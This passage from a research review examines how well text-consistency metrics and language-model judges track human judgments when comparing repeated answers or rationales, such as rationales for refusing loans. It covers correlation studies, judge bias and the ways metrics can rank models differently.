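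Some evidence suggests that the share is large. Participants rated pairs of story answers about one point higher, on average, than pairs of responses to user prompts. Wu and colleagues call the choice of prompt a major contributor to consistency, and contrast a question about where the first modern Olympics took place with one about how language models can help in daily life. The highest uncertainty at any token correlates at 0.75 with the human score of a single response, although it isn't based on any comparison with the other nine responses. The most likely reason is that this uncertainty separates prompts on which the model is sure of its answer from prompts on which it isn't.

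Pooling also changes the order of the metrics. BLEU has a higher correlation with human judgments than BERTScore over all pairs (0.74 vs. 0.71), but a slightly lower one when each metric's six separate correlations are averaged (0.67 vs. 0.68). Each of those six correlations still pools many prompts, so the correlations within individual prompts could be even lower.

A bank that wants to know which refusals rest on unstable reasons needs a metric that correctly ranks applications by how consistent their rationales are, and the set-level result is some evidence that a metric can do this. To find the one rationale that differs from the others on a particular application, the bank needs a metric that works within an application, and the study offers little evidence of that. Sets of loan rationales may also be harder to tell apart than the sets in the study, because loan refusals are similar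 in topic, length and style, while Wu and colleagues' prompts ranged from one-word facts to open-ended advice. With less variation between decisions, a pooled correlation would fall towards the correlation within them.

### Yes/no judgments of paraphrased answers

In 2022, Raj and colleagues also studied answers, but asked people only whether two answers were semantically equivalent. They gave language models several paraphrases of each question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. Three volunteers labelled 903 pairs of answers to 100 of the questions as "consistent" or "inconsistent", and their agreement was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.84). In 2023, Raj and colleagues had three volunteers label pairs of answers that a stronger model, text-davinci-003, gave to 100 TruthfulQA questions, and kappa was 0.9.

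| Metric | Correlation with people, 2022 | Correlation with people, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | not tested | 0.83 |
| Entailment | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | not tested |
| Paraphrase detection | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE (single words) | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Named-entity overlap | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Paraphrase detection uses a classifier trained to recognise when two sentences mean the same thing, and named-entity overlap counts shared names, such as those of people and places. The 2022 study also tested contradiction, which had a correlation of −0.28 with human judgments. A contradiction score is therefore a weak guide even for factual answers, which usually conflict when they differ.

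The four metrics that appear in both columns rank in the same order and have similar values, even though the answers came from different models. This agreement is useful support, but it comes from one team and one set of questions.

Entropy's lead over entailment is harder to interpret. Entropy has only one value per set of answers, so the researchers presumably averaged the human labels for each question before making the comparison, which removes noise. If they compared entailment scores with human labels pair by pair, the noise in individual labels would have lowered the correlation. Yes/no labels also limit the rho that a finely graded score can reach on single pairs, to 0.87 if half of the pairs are consistent and to 0.52 if only a tenth are.

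The two metrics also used different models to compare answers. The entailment score applied a classifier to the unshortened answers. For entropy, Raj and colleagues prompted the language model Flan-T5-XL to reduce each answer to a few words and then decide which short answers matched. In one of their prompts, a paragraph on whether eating watermelon seeds is harmful becomes "Nothing; they are safe to eat." Much of the advantage may come from this shortening rather than from the entropy formula. Wu and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, with an entailment classifier and no shortening, and found that it followed human ratings less closely than their ensemble.

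*Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) almost certainly reuses the 2023 annotations, although it doesn't say so, and so probably isn't independent confirmation of the 2023 result. It reports three volunteers, a sample of 100, a kappa of 0.9, and correlations of 0.73 for entailment, 0.55 for paraphrase detection and 0.26 for ROUGE, all on text-davinci-003. Other results match too. In both papers, text-davinci-003's average entailment score is 35.5 without the researchers' prompting method and 84.4 with it. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce the same scores, since the 2025 paper names a different model as the source of the paraphrased questions.

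The label on the 0.26 did change, from ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, in 2023 to ROUGE-L, which measures the longest shared sequence, in 2025. The two measures gave text-davinci-003 very different average scores (15.6 and 41.1), so one of the labels is probably a mistake. Either way, the 2025 figures are not a replication, so the studies in favour of entailment represent two rounds of annotation rather than three.

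### Why word overlap fails in one study and not in the other

ROUGE scores 0.73 against human judgments in the study by Wu and colleagues, slightly above BERTScore. In the 2022 study by Raj and colleagues, it scores 0.32, far below BERTScore's 0.54. Both studies used at least some short factual answers, so the type of text can't fully explain the difference.

The main difference is probably the source of the variation. Wu and colleagues sampled the same prompt repeatedly, and a model that repeats its meaning under those conditions tends to repeat its wording too. Raj and colleagues changed the wording of the question, which changed the wording of the answer. In their 2023 results, text-davinci-003 had an average ROUGE-1 score of 15.6 out of 100 when it answered paraphrased questions and 64.9 when it answered one fixed question at a range of temperatures. The entailment score rose much less,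 from 35.5 to 67.0. Paraphrased questions therefore produce many answers that agree in meaning but share few words, and word-overlap metrics don't detect that agreement.

It also makes the opposite error. The 2025 paper includes two answers by a Llama 2 model about when the Earth is closest to the Sun. One gives perihelion, in early January, and the other gives aphelion, around July 4. The answers can't both be right, but most of their remaining words are the same.

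The rating scale also matters. Wu and colleagues' instructions include an example in which one sentence describes birds flying out of a nest and the other describes birds flying into it. The pair gets a 2 because the sentences share some details. On that scale, people often give partial credit for shared words, as ROUGE does. A yes/no question about equivalence allows no partial credit. In the same study, identical responses and easy differences between prompts raise every metric's correlation, which leaves less room for the metrics to differ.

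Rationales sampled from one prompt are generated much like Wu and colleagues' responses, but their wording may be more like that of the paraphrased answers, because there are many ways to say that an applicant has too much debt. A simple check is to measure how much wording is shared among rationales that people judge to give the same reason. If they share little, Raj and colleagues' results are the better guide, and word overlap is a poor choice of metric.

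### Sets of explanations

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) is the closest test on explanations. It tested 12 diversity metrics on three kinds of text. One kind, from the ComVE dataset, explains why a statement makes no sense. For a claim about driving a car to space, one set of explanations says that space travel needs special vehicles, that the trip would be dangerous and impractical, and that the technology doesn't exist. Another set gives the last reason three times in slightly different words. A good consistency metric for rationales should separate these two sets.

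GPT-4o's ratings of each set's diversity served as the standard, and a person's judgment was used only to check them. A metric scores a point whenever it agrees with GPT-4o on which of two sets is more diverse, so guessing would give 50%.

Some of the metrics compare wording. Self-BLEU, for instance, is the average BLEU score between members of a set. Others compare embeddings, including one version of the Vendi score, which estimates how many different items a set effectively contains. It starts from a table of similarities between all members, divides it by their number, and takes the eigenvalues λ, which sum to 1 and show how the set divides into distinct directions:

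Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If R1 and R2 have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to R3, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the Vendi score is 1.89. This equals 2 to the power 0.918, where 0.918 is the semantic entropy of the same set. But the Vendi score can also be computed from similarities between 0 and 1, so a rationale such as R4, which gives both reasons, doesn't have to go into a single cluster.

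On ComVE, self-BLEU, which compares wording, agreed with GPT-4o on 77.3% of the choices, and the best Vendi score, which compares embeddings, agreed on 77.4%. On CommonGen, where sentences had to contain certain words, such as "dog" and "frisbee", self-BLEU agreed on only 48% to 53%, against 72% to 81% for the embedding metrics. The gap was smaller on the third dataset, where sentences relate two concepts, with agreement of about 60% for self-BLEU and 67% for the embedding metrics.

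Much of the gap on CommonGen comes from sentences that Zhang and colleagues spoiled on purpose by shuffling the words or asking for nonsense. With GPT-4-turbo's sentences, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o on 73.5% of the choices between well-formed sets but only 27.6% of those between spoiled sets, because it scores scrambled sentences as highly diverse. The best Vendi score stayed near 80% on both. A gap also appeared on ComVE when spoiled sets were added. Current models seldom write scrambled rationales, so the results for well-formed sets are more relevant. On those sets, the embedding metric's advantage on CommonGen was 4 to 10 points, depending on which model wrote the sentences.

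The tie on ComVE suggests that word overlap can work when explanations that repeat a reason also repeat its wording, as in the car example. But the tie is weak evidence about human judgment. Five trained annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 80.6% of 70 pairs of sets, but those sets came from CommonGen, not ComVE, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.45). If GPT-4o matches people 81% of the time and a metric matches GPT-4o 81% of the time, the metric would match people only about 69% of the time, assuming independent errors. Zhang and colleagues also dropped pairs of sets that GPT-4o had rated almost equally, which removed the hardest choices.

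### What carries over to rationales

A limited search found no studies in which people judged whether several rationales for one decision agree. Some studies come close. For example, *AnnoLLM* (2023) had ChatGPT write five explanations for the same labelled example, then used each in a prompt for labelling new examples. The five prompts performed about equally well, and the paper concludes that the explanations were sufficiently consistent in quality. But explanations that give different reasons could be equally helpful in a prompt, and the study did not compare the reasons.

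Other studies had people read rationales but asked them about something other than consistency. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), three annotators judged whether a rationale was enough to derive the model's decision about an image, and they agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.996). R1 and R3 would both pass this test, since each is enough to explain a loan refusal.

Mikhailov and colleagues do check an entailment model's classifications of rationales against human judgments. Where the judge model's verdict conflicted with the human labels, the entailment model classified 65.8% of the rationales as implying the judge model's verdict. Human readers, on a smaller sample of 465 rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, put the share at the 87% already mentioned. The entailment model missed connections that people saw, and an entailment-based consistency metric might well fail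 to recognize the same reason when it is worded differently.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found that people can also miss differences. Annotators rated the coherence of moral reasoning texts, some of which kept to one ethical framework while others moved between several. The three types of text received average ratings of 81.2, 81.3 and 81.2, although the first criterion on the form was consistency of framework. The result concerns consistency within one text, but it suggests that a general question about coherence won't necessarily lead raters to consider the reasons.

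The most useful finding for rationales from the work on short answers is that entailment follows human judgments better than word overlap does when texts can express the same meaning in many ways. It is less certain how well entailment works on longer texts. In the 2025 paper, Raj and colleagues tried their metrics on 200 questions that call for long explanations. The entailment score of a Llama 3 model fell to 0.08, compared with 0.22 on TruthfulQA. On a question about why a football team would run up the middle on its first two plays, the metrics gave a low score to an answer that Raj and colleagues considered essentially the same as the reference.

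Shortening each rationale before comparing it, as in the 2023 entropy score, could help. Both R1 and R5 (the one that adds a house move) would become "too much debt", so they would match in a comparison of main reasons. But shortening might also drop the short time in the job from R4 and leave only the debt, so the prompt would have to ask for every reason that mattered to the decision.

The correlations themselves don't carry over to rationales. The closest case in Wu and colleagues' results is probably Mistral on user prompts, where responses are long, relatively few texts are repeated, and there is often no single right answer. In that case, the four metrics' correlations with human judgments were between 0.51 and 0.57. That range is a more realistic starting expectation than 0.75 or 0.83 for a metric that has to detect the same reason rather than the same meaning.

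## Can a language model replace the human judges?

Human ratings are slow and expensive. Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, paid trained annotators $450 for 30 hours of work on 300 explanations. ChatGPT rated the same explanations in two hours for $2.

A language model can be the consistency metric itself. In *AXCEL*, Sreekar, Verma and colleagues (2024) built such a metric, which scores a text's consistency, explains the score and points to the inconsistent passages. They report that it detects inconsistencies better than earlier metrics in summaries, free text and descriptions of data, though none of these tasks involves comparing reasons. A language model can also replace people as the standard for testing other metrics, as GPT-4o did in the study of diversity metrics on ComVE explanations.

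If a language model judge is used as a metric, researchers can find its errors by comparing its ratings with human ratings. But if it replaces the human ratings as the standard, its errors are treated as correct, and any metric that makes the same errors gets credit for them.

### Judges and people on the same explanations

*ACORN* (Brassard et al., 2024) contains human ratings of 3,500 explanations for answers to commonsense questions, some written by people and some by GPT-3.5. Five people rated each explanation on eight criteria, and the researchers compared their majority votes with the ratings of four language models. The best Spearman correlation was 0.93 for whether an explanation contrasts the possible answers, 0.84 for which answer it supports, and only 0.54 for whether it contains unnecessary information. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average correlation of 0.72. These figures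 may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose each model's prompt by how well its ratings matched the human ones.

The study covers the quality of single explanations, not whether two explanations agree, but its weakest result, on spotting unnecessary information, is still relevant to comparing rationales within a set. To match R1 (debt) with R5 (debt and a house move), a judge has to recognize that the move is a side issue. If judges are poor at spotting unnecessary information, they may be poor at this too.

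When one of the stronger models replaced a randomly chosen person, agreement within the group usually stayed the same or rose slightly. The models therefore behaved much like one more rater, but were not a substitute for several. The majority vote of two people and a model correlated at 0.83 with the original five-person vote, compared with 0.89 for three people. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the five-person vote includes the votes of those three but not the model's. Brassard and colleagues recommend against replacing human raters completely.

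Huang and colleagues tested how a judge's performance depends on the rating scale. They had GPT-3.5 rate how informative and how clear human-written explanations about logical inference, misinformation and hate speech were. They scored its ratings with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how often an assigned label is right with how many of the cases that deserve the label receive it.

| Scale | F1 against trained annotators | Difference from always giving the most common label |
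|---|---|---|
| Low or high | 0.85 to 1.00 | −0.01 to +0.28 |
| Low, moderate or high | 0.64 to 0.90 | +0.06 to +0.34 |
| Seven points | 0.36 to 0.58 | +0.08 to +0.35 |

Most of the explanations were good, so a rater who always answered "high" on the two-level scale would nearly match GPT-3.5's seemingly excellent scores. For the clarity of hate speech explanations, GPT-3.5 scored 0.95, slightly lower than that rater would have. GPT-3.5 is a 2023 model, and newer judges can probably handle the seven-point scale better, but uneven labels would still inflate the scores of a judge that answers yes or no to "same reason?".

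The quality of the human ratings also matters. Huang and colleagues first hired crowdworkers, whose ratings agreed so poorly (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.139) that the researchers replaced them with trained graduate students, whose ratings reached 0.721. Agreement among three runs of ChatGPT was 0.743. A model's ratings can therefore be as consistent across runs as trained people's ratings are with each other, but this doesn't show whether the model's ratings match the human ones.

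A language model's judgments can also depend on the order of the texts. Zhang and colleagues first asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more diverse, with the sets in random order, and it chose the second set in 87.0% of cases. The second set should be more diverse about half the time, so GPT-4o could be right in at most about 63% of cases: the 50% in which the second set was more diverse, plus the 13% in which it chose the first. The researchers then had GPT-4o score each set separately from 1 to 5 and averaged five runs. These averaged scores produced the 81% agreement with trained annotators on CommonGen sentences. That figure comes from only 70 pairs of sets, so its 95% interval is roughly 71% to 90%.

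A judge that compares two rationales for agreement doesn't have to pick a winner, so a preference for the second text can't affect it in quite the same way. But the order might still matter. For example, if the judge checks whether everything in the first text appears in the second, it might accept R1 followed by R5 and reject R5 followed by R1. An easy test is to run both orders and count how often the verdict changes.

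### When the standard is circular

Suppose people respond only to whether two rationales give the same reason, while a language model judge responds equally to the reason and to shared wording. If sharing a reason and sharing wording are uncorrelated, the judge's correlation with people is 0.71, about the same as GPT-4o's average in *ACORN*. A metric that measures only shared wording also has a correlation of 0.71 with the judge, but its correlation with people is 0. A study that used this judge as the standard would wrongly endorse this metric.

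More generally, if a is the judge's correlation with people and b is the metric's correlation with the judge, the metric's correlation with people must lie within these limits:

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The formula also works for Spearman's rho, which is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. For a metric that correlates with the judge at 0.75:

| Judge's correlation with people | Metric's lowest possible correlation with people | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
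|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The low end applies when the judge and the metric make the same errors. If both were trained on the same labelled sentence pairs, both might label R1 and R2 as different because neither strictly implies the other. Both might also give higher scores to texts that share a tone or layout. If the judge is the model that wrote the rationales, or a closely related one, it may treat its own stock phrases as equivalent where a loan officer would see two different complaints. That would make its own rationale sets look more consistent than those of other models.

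*R-Align* has a version of this problem. In its benchmarks, a model chooses the better of two chatbot responses and explains the choice. Gemini-3-Pro writes the reference rationales, in two of the three benchmarks from nothing more than the responses and the correct choice, and in the third (HelpSteer3) by merging the comments of human annotators. It then decides whether each model's rationale captures the core reasoning of the reference. The paper calls a right choice with a rejected rationale "spurious correctness". Gemini-3-Pro is also one of the models tested, and it has the lowest rate on all three benchmarks:

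| Model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5-thinking | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |

Gemini-3-Pro's lead on rationales was proportionally largest on PPE-Preference, even though it made the right choice less often there than the other three models (62.7%, against 64.7% to 69.8%). It may still reason better, it may have got mainly the easy cases right, or it may recognise its own reasoning in the reference. Having a different model write the references and judge the matches would help to separate these explanations.

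In the paper's human check, annotators judged 53 rationales from HelpSteer3, and Gemini-3-Pro's verdicts had an F1 of 0.90 against theirs. All 53 rationales came from Qwen3-14B, so the check doesn't test whether Gemini-3-Pro is lenient towards its own rationales. The annotators also compared each rationale with a reference that Gemini-3-Pro had written, so they weren't checking whether the reference gave the right reason.

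An F1 of 0.90 should also be compared with the score of a judge that passes everything, which is 2p/(1 + p) if a share p of the rationales deserves to pass. Gemini-3-Pro accepted about 60% of Qwen3-14B's rationales on HelpSteer3, 80% on RewardBench 2 and 63% on PPE-Preference, so passing everything would score about 0.75, 0.89 and 0.77. The human check's score is higher than all three. But when *R-Align* looked for a cheaper judge, the small model Qwen3-8B had F1 scores of 0.76, 0.89 and 0.77 against Gemini-3-Pro. If the test used rationales of similar quality and counted acceptances as the positive class, Qwen3-8B did little or no better than a judge that passes everything. The best of the cheaper judges, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 0.84, 0.91 and 0.84.

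The paper concedes that a correct choice can have several valid reasons, but argues that this matters little in practice because strong models mostly agree with the reference. That argument is circular too, since Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference and judged the agreement. Better support comes from an experiment outside the judging step, in which the researchers trained another model on feedback from several of the tested models and compared the results with the benchmark scores. The share of right choices with accepted rationales correlated with the trained model's performance at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for the share of right choices alone. Gemini-3-Pro's verdicts therefore contain useful information, at least when averaged over a benchmark for a small group of models.

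### Matching reasons one by one

In MetaJudge, the method behind the "Rationale Consistency" score of Wang and colleagues, the judge assesses how well single reasons match, which is a narrower task than deciding whether two whole rationales agree.

The method begins with human comments from HelpSteer3, where three annotators explain which of two chatbot responses they prefer. GPT-5 splits these comments into single reasons, merges duplicates, and drops vague or conflicting statements. The researchers kept cases with three to seven reasons, which left 1,000 cases with an average of 4.37 reasons each. They inspected 93 of the lists of reasons and found them faithful to the comments.

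Each model under test then lists five reasons of its own, in order of importance, before giving its verdict. A judge compares the two lists and gives each human reason a score from 0 to 1. A full match with the same evidence gets 1, a match that lacks minor details gets 0.75, and a reason the model barely touches on gets 0.25. General complaints that don't locate the fault get 0.

Each reason can belong to only one match, and the method looks for the set of matches with the highest total. The case's score is that total divided by the number of human reasons. Averaged over N cases, this gives:

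RC = (1/N) × Σ (best total for case k / number of human reasons in case k)

This is a soft recall: recall because it measures how many of the human reasons the model recovers, and soft because partial matches count.

Suppose a loan officer and a model each give two reasons. The model's first reason matches the officer's first at 1 and second at 0.75, while its second matches only the officer's second, at 0.25. Without the one-to-one rule, the score would be (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875. With the rule, the best total is 1 + 0.25, so the score is 0.625. Under the published prompt, however, the judge returns only the best match for each human reason, which here would be the model's first reason both times. The 0.25 match would be missing, so applying the rule afterwards would give 0.5. The formula and the prompt can therefore produce different scores for the same lists.

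In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for ads for a product called "Tips", with the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress and a limit of 100. The human list has four points:

- Response A leaves out the product name.
- Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads.
- Response A goes over 100 characters.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both correctly prefer B. The rationale from o3-mini cites B's emoji, clear labels and heading about staying under 100 characters, and it scores 0 out of 4. The rationale from o3 points out that A is too long and lacks the name, and that B omits playing in advance, so it scores 3 out of 4.

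The example shows how a correct verdict can rest on different reasons from those people give. The score also depends on how strict the judge is. o3-mini's rationale mentions the character limit, although it relies on B's heading instead of a count, and a more lenient judge might have given it 0.25 for that point.

### What agreement between evaluators proves

Wang and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge matters by comparing scores from Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1. R² was 0.983, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.99, and the two scores typically differed by 0.006.

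Each score is a model's average over many cases, so differences between the two judges on single cases can cancel out. If those differences are random and the averages cover all 1,000 cases, a typical difference of 0.006 between averages is compatible with a typical difference of 0.006 × √1000, or 0.19, on a single case. When a case has four human reasons, each counts for 0.25, so the judges could typically disagree by about three-quarters of a reason per case and still give models almost identical scores.

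Agreement between the judges also doesn't show that they agree with people. Both judges followed the same strict instructions, and both might reject matches that a person would accept. The 93 inspected cases tested how human comments were split, and none of the reliability checks compared the judges' matches with human matches of the same reasons.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar gap between averages and single cases on another task. Its judges used explanations to predict a model's answers to other questions about the same Wikipedia passage. For Llama-3-8B, chain-of-thought rationales, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, raised exact-match accuracy by 24.0 percentage points with GPT-5-mini as the judge and by 17.9 points with DeepSeek-R1. These rationales were the most helpful type with either judge, although the judges'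 individual predictions sometimes differed. The results therefore give more support for using a language model to rank types of rationale than for relying on its score for a particular rationale.

MetaJudge's other reliability check uses a second benchmark, which covers creative writing and has different annotators. Models ranked similarly on the two benchmarks (Spearman's rho = 0.85). This is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one group of annotators or one kind of text. But stronger models would probably do better on both benchmarks even if the judge made many matching errors, for instance by giving too much credit to detailed reasons.

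The creative-writing benchmark also leaves out the hardest cases. It began with 350 samples, each with three annotators, but the researchers kept only the 207 on which the annotators agreed. The result therefore doesn't cover the other 41%, whereas a bank has to decide loan applications even when its officers disagree about them.

The best models score only around 0.4, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that models have substantial room to improve. Judging whether they do requires knowing how a second human expert scores against the first. Given how much human reasons varied in *LiTEx*, that expert might also score well below 1.

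The choice of models in the pipeline may also introduce bias. GPT-5 splits the human comments and is also one of the 19 models scored. In one case about a false claim that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised her ministers, GPT-5 scores 100% on a list it had extracted, while DeepSeek-R1 scores 0%. At least part of that difference is real, because DeepSeek-R1 praised the unsupported statement that the annotators had criticised. But GPT-5 may also match reasons more easily when it has phrased them. For creative writing, Gemini-3-Flash merged the annotators' comments and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first, so the model that prepares the list doesn't always rank first.

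### From human reasons to repeated rationales

MetaJudge measures whether a model gives the same reasons as people, which is a different sense of consistency from agreement between runs. With some changes, its matching step could still compare two rationales from the same model.

Recall depends on which list is the reference. R4 (debt and a short time in the job) includes everything in R1 (debt), but R1 includes only half of R4. Because neither rationale is the correct one, a pair score could average the two recalls (0.75 here) or use the stricter Jaccard index.

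The pair R1 and R5 gets the same scores as the pair R1 and R4, because the house move counts as much as the short time in the job. Taking the order of the reasons into account could help. For training, Wang and colleagues use average precision, which gives more credit to matches near the top of the model's list. If a model recovers both of two reference reasons, it scores 1 when they are its first two reasons and 0.325 when they are its fourth and fifth. A similar rule for repeated rationales would give more weight to the main reason, if the model ranks its reasons reliably.

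The prompts also need rewriting. MetaJudge gives vague reasons a 0, which makes sense when the aim is to reward careful checking. But if a model says "The applicant is a poor risk" on every run, a consistency metric should count that as the same reason each time. The splitting prompt also lets GPT-5 fill in details from the material under evaluation. On loan rationales, it could add the same income figure from the application to both R1 and R2, making them look more alike than they are. Splitting should therefore use only the rationale, although the same model may still produce different lists from the same text.

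People would then need to check the matching step directly. They could label pairs of single reasons from the same decision, including paraphrases, such as R1 and R2, and different reasons on the same topic, such as high debts and missed payments. If half of the pairs match, a judge that accepts every pair will be right 50% of the time. The judge should come from a different model family than the model that wrote the rationales and see each pair in both orders. With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 9 for 70 pairs.

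## Do different metrics rank the same rationales in the same order?

Checking a metric against human judgments requires human labels, but comparing two metrics on the same texts does not. Raj and colleagues (2023) compared six consistency metrics this way, using answers to factual questions rather than rationales. They scored text-davinci-003's answers to paraphrases of each question, then correlated the metrics' scores for individual questions.

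### Agreement on single questions

Semantic entropy agreed closely with two of the other metrics and barely at all with two more:

| Metric | Correlation with entropy | Correlation expected from agreement with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Paraphrase detection | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| ROUGE (single words) | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Named-entity overlap | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The last column is each metric's correlation with human judgments multiplied by entropy's (0.83). This product estimates how strongly the metric would correlate with entropy if the two were related only through their agreement with human judgments. The actual correlations with entropy are at or below this estimate for ROUGE and named-entity overlap. They are far above it for entailment and paraphrase detection, so these two metrics share something with entropy that the human labels don't contain.

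The metrics may agree with each other more than with people partly because they detect differences that the volunteers' yes/no labels don't capture. But shared errors would have the same effect. Paraphrase detection is the more suspicious case, because it agrees with entropy at 0.87 and with people at only 0.55.

The entailment and paraphrase scores are likely to share errors because both come from versions of one language model, DeBERTa, which the researchers trained on different sets of labelled sentence pairs. If DeBERTa handles a negation or an unusual phrase incorrectly, both scores can be wrong in the same direction. The entropy score uses Flan-T5-XL instead, so its agreement with the other two is better evidence than their agreement with each other.

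The formulas can also force agreement. Each question had four paraphrases and therefore four answers, which can form groups of equivalent meaning in only five ways:

| Group sizes | Mean agreement (C) | Entropy in bits (H) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 2, 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

C falls at every step where H rises. If both formulas used the same groups, they would rank any collection of four-answer sets identically, even if the groups were random. The same is true for sets of three or five answers. The two formulas can differ only for sets of six or more, as in the earlier example of two sets with the same C. A high correlation between mean agreement and entropy on small sets is therefore no evidence that either is valid.

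The correlations with entropy are positive, so Raj and colleagues must have reversed or dropped its sign, but they don't explain this. BLEURT, which they used to score the accuracy of answers against reference answers, correlated with entropy at 0.44. This is higher than the correlations for ROUGE and named-entity overlap, which are supposed to measure consistency. The paper's conclusion that accuracy and consistency are unrelated is therefore a little too strong for this pair of measures.

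### From single questions to whole models

A buyer choosing between models needs a ranking of models, not of questions. These are the average scores of five models on paraphrased questions, before the researchers applied their method for improving consistency:

| Model | Entailment | Paraphrase detection | ROUGE | Named-entity overlap | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 35.5 | 53.9 | 15.6 | 30.6 | 1.4 |
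| Flan-T5 XL | 26.5 | 43.6 | 4.0 | 12.1 | 1.6 |
| StableVicuna-13B | 24.9 | 38.5 | 9.5 | 18.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2-13B | 13.6 | 20.7 | 3.8 | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 13.3 | 24.4 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.7 |

Each metric has its own floor, so the raw values in a row can't be compared, but the metrics' rankings of the models can. Entailment and paraphrase detection differ only in the last two places, where Llama 2 and OPT-6.7B swap. They put the other nine of the ten pairs of models in the same order, so Kendall's tau is 0.8. Entailment and ROUGE differ only in the order of Flan-T5 XL and StableVicuna, which also gives 0.8. Paraphrase detection and ROUGE differ on both of these pairs, which gives 0.6.

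These values are high compared with the item-level correlations for word overlap. The difference is largest for named-entity overlap. Its correlation with entropy across single questions is only 0.04, but it ranks the five models in the same order as entropy does, apart from the tie between Llama 2 and OPT-6.7B.

Averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose two metrics both reflect a real difference between models, with a variance of 1, and each also varies independently from question to question, with a variance of 24. Within any one model, the two metrics are uncorrelated. Across all questions and models, their correlation is 1/25, or 0.04. But averaging over the benchmark's 817 questions reduces the question-to-question variance to 24/817, or 0.03, and the correlation between model averages is 1/1.03, or 0.97.

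Averaging each model's scores preserves whatever the two metrics have in common across models, which need not be consistency. Text-davinci-003 follows instructions better than OPT-6.7B, and a model that answers in a regular format will repeat more words, names and meanings. All five metrics could rise together for that reason, so agreement between metrics at model level is weaker evidence of validity than it appears.

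Five models are also very few. If two metrics ordered five models at random, tau would still be 0.8 or higher about 4% of the time and 0.6 or higher about 12% of the time. The models all date from 2022 or 2023, and the texts were answers rather than rationales, so the example is more useful for showing the arithmetic than for predicting how current models would rank on rationales.

### Which swaps matter

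The swap between Llama 2 and OPT-6.7B is probably noise, because their entailment scores differ by only 0.3 points. If scores on single questions had a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two averages over 817 questions would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

The other swap is harder to dismiss, because StableVicuna's ROUGE score is more than twice Flan-T5 XL's and because the swap persists when the prompt stays fixed. When Raj and colleagues asked the same question at a range of temperatures, which is closer to how people collect rationales, entailment and paraphrase detection ranked all five models in the same order. ROUGE still ranked StableVicuna above Flan-T5 XL (36.1 to 24.5), while entailment ranked it below (43.9 to 49.0).

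One explanation is that StableVicuna repeats more of its wording while Flan-T5 XL repeats slightly more of its meaning. In that case ROUGE would misrank the two models on consistency of meaning. But entropy, the metric that matched human judgments best, also ranks StableVicuna as more consistent, at 1.5 bits versus 1.6 for Flan-T5 XL on paraphrased questions and 2.1 versus 2.4 across temperatures. The volunteers labelled only answers by text-davinci-003, so there are no human judgments of these two models to check the rankings against.

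Entailment and ROUGE rank the models in the same order when the differences between models are large. The researchers' prompting method shows a model several of its earlier answers and asks it to choose one. This raised Flan-T5 XL's entailment score on paraphrased questions to 66.3 and lowered StableVicuna's to 10.3. ROUGE then also ranked Flan-T5 XL higher, at 32.2 to 4.4. The choice of metric matters most when the models are close, which is also when a buyer is most likely to need a metric.

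Metrics can also agree better when scoring single questions than when ranking models. Contradiction correlates with entropy at 0.57 across questions. But the paper tested eight models, which form 28 pairs, and entropy ranks one model above the other in 26 of them. Contradiction gives the same order for only 17 of those 26 pairs, when guessing would give 13. By contradiction, the small model OPT-350M is more consistent than Flan-T5 XL (27.0 to 33.6, where lower is better), although its entailment score is only 6.5, compared with 26.5 for Flan-T5 XL. Many of OPT-350M's answers apparently neither imply nor contradict each other, like the loan rationales about debt and job tenure.

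### Same evidence, different deciding reason

The metrics above disagree about the same property, but metrics can also disagree because they compare different parts of a rationale. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a person or an AI had come up with a document's ideas, and which had written its prose. Each model listed its evidence with quotations, explained what each item suggested, and then named the factor that decided its verdict. The study compares these rationales between different models rather than comparing repeated rationales from the same model.

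A judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, read two rationales for the same document and grouped items that made the same point. If G is the number of groups and U₁ and U₂ are the numbers of items that match nothing in the other rationale:

evidence F1 = 2G / (2G + U₁ + U₂)

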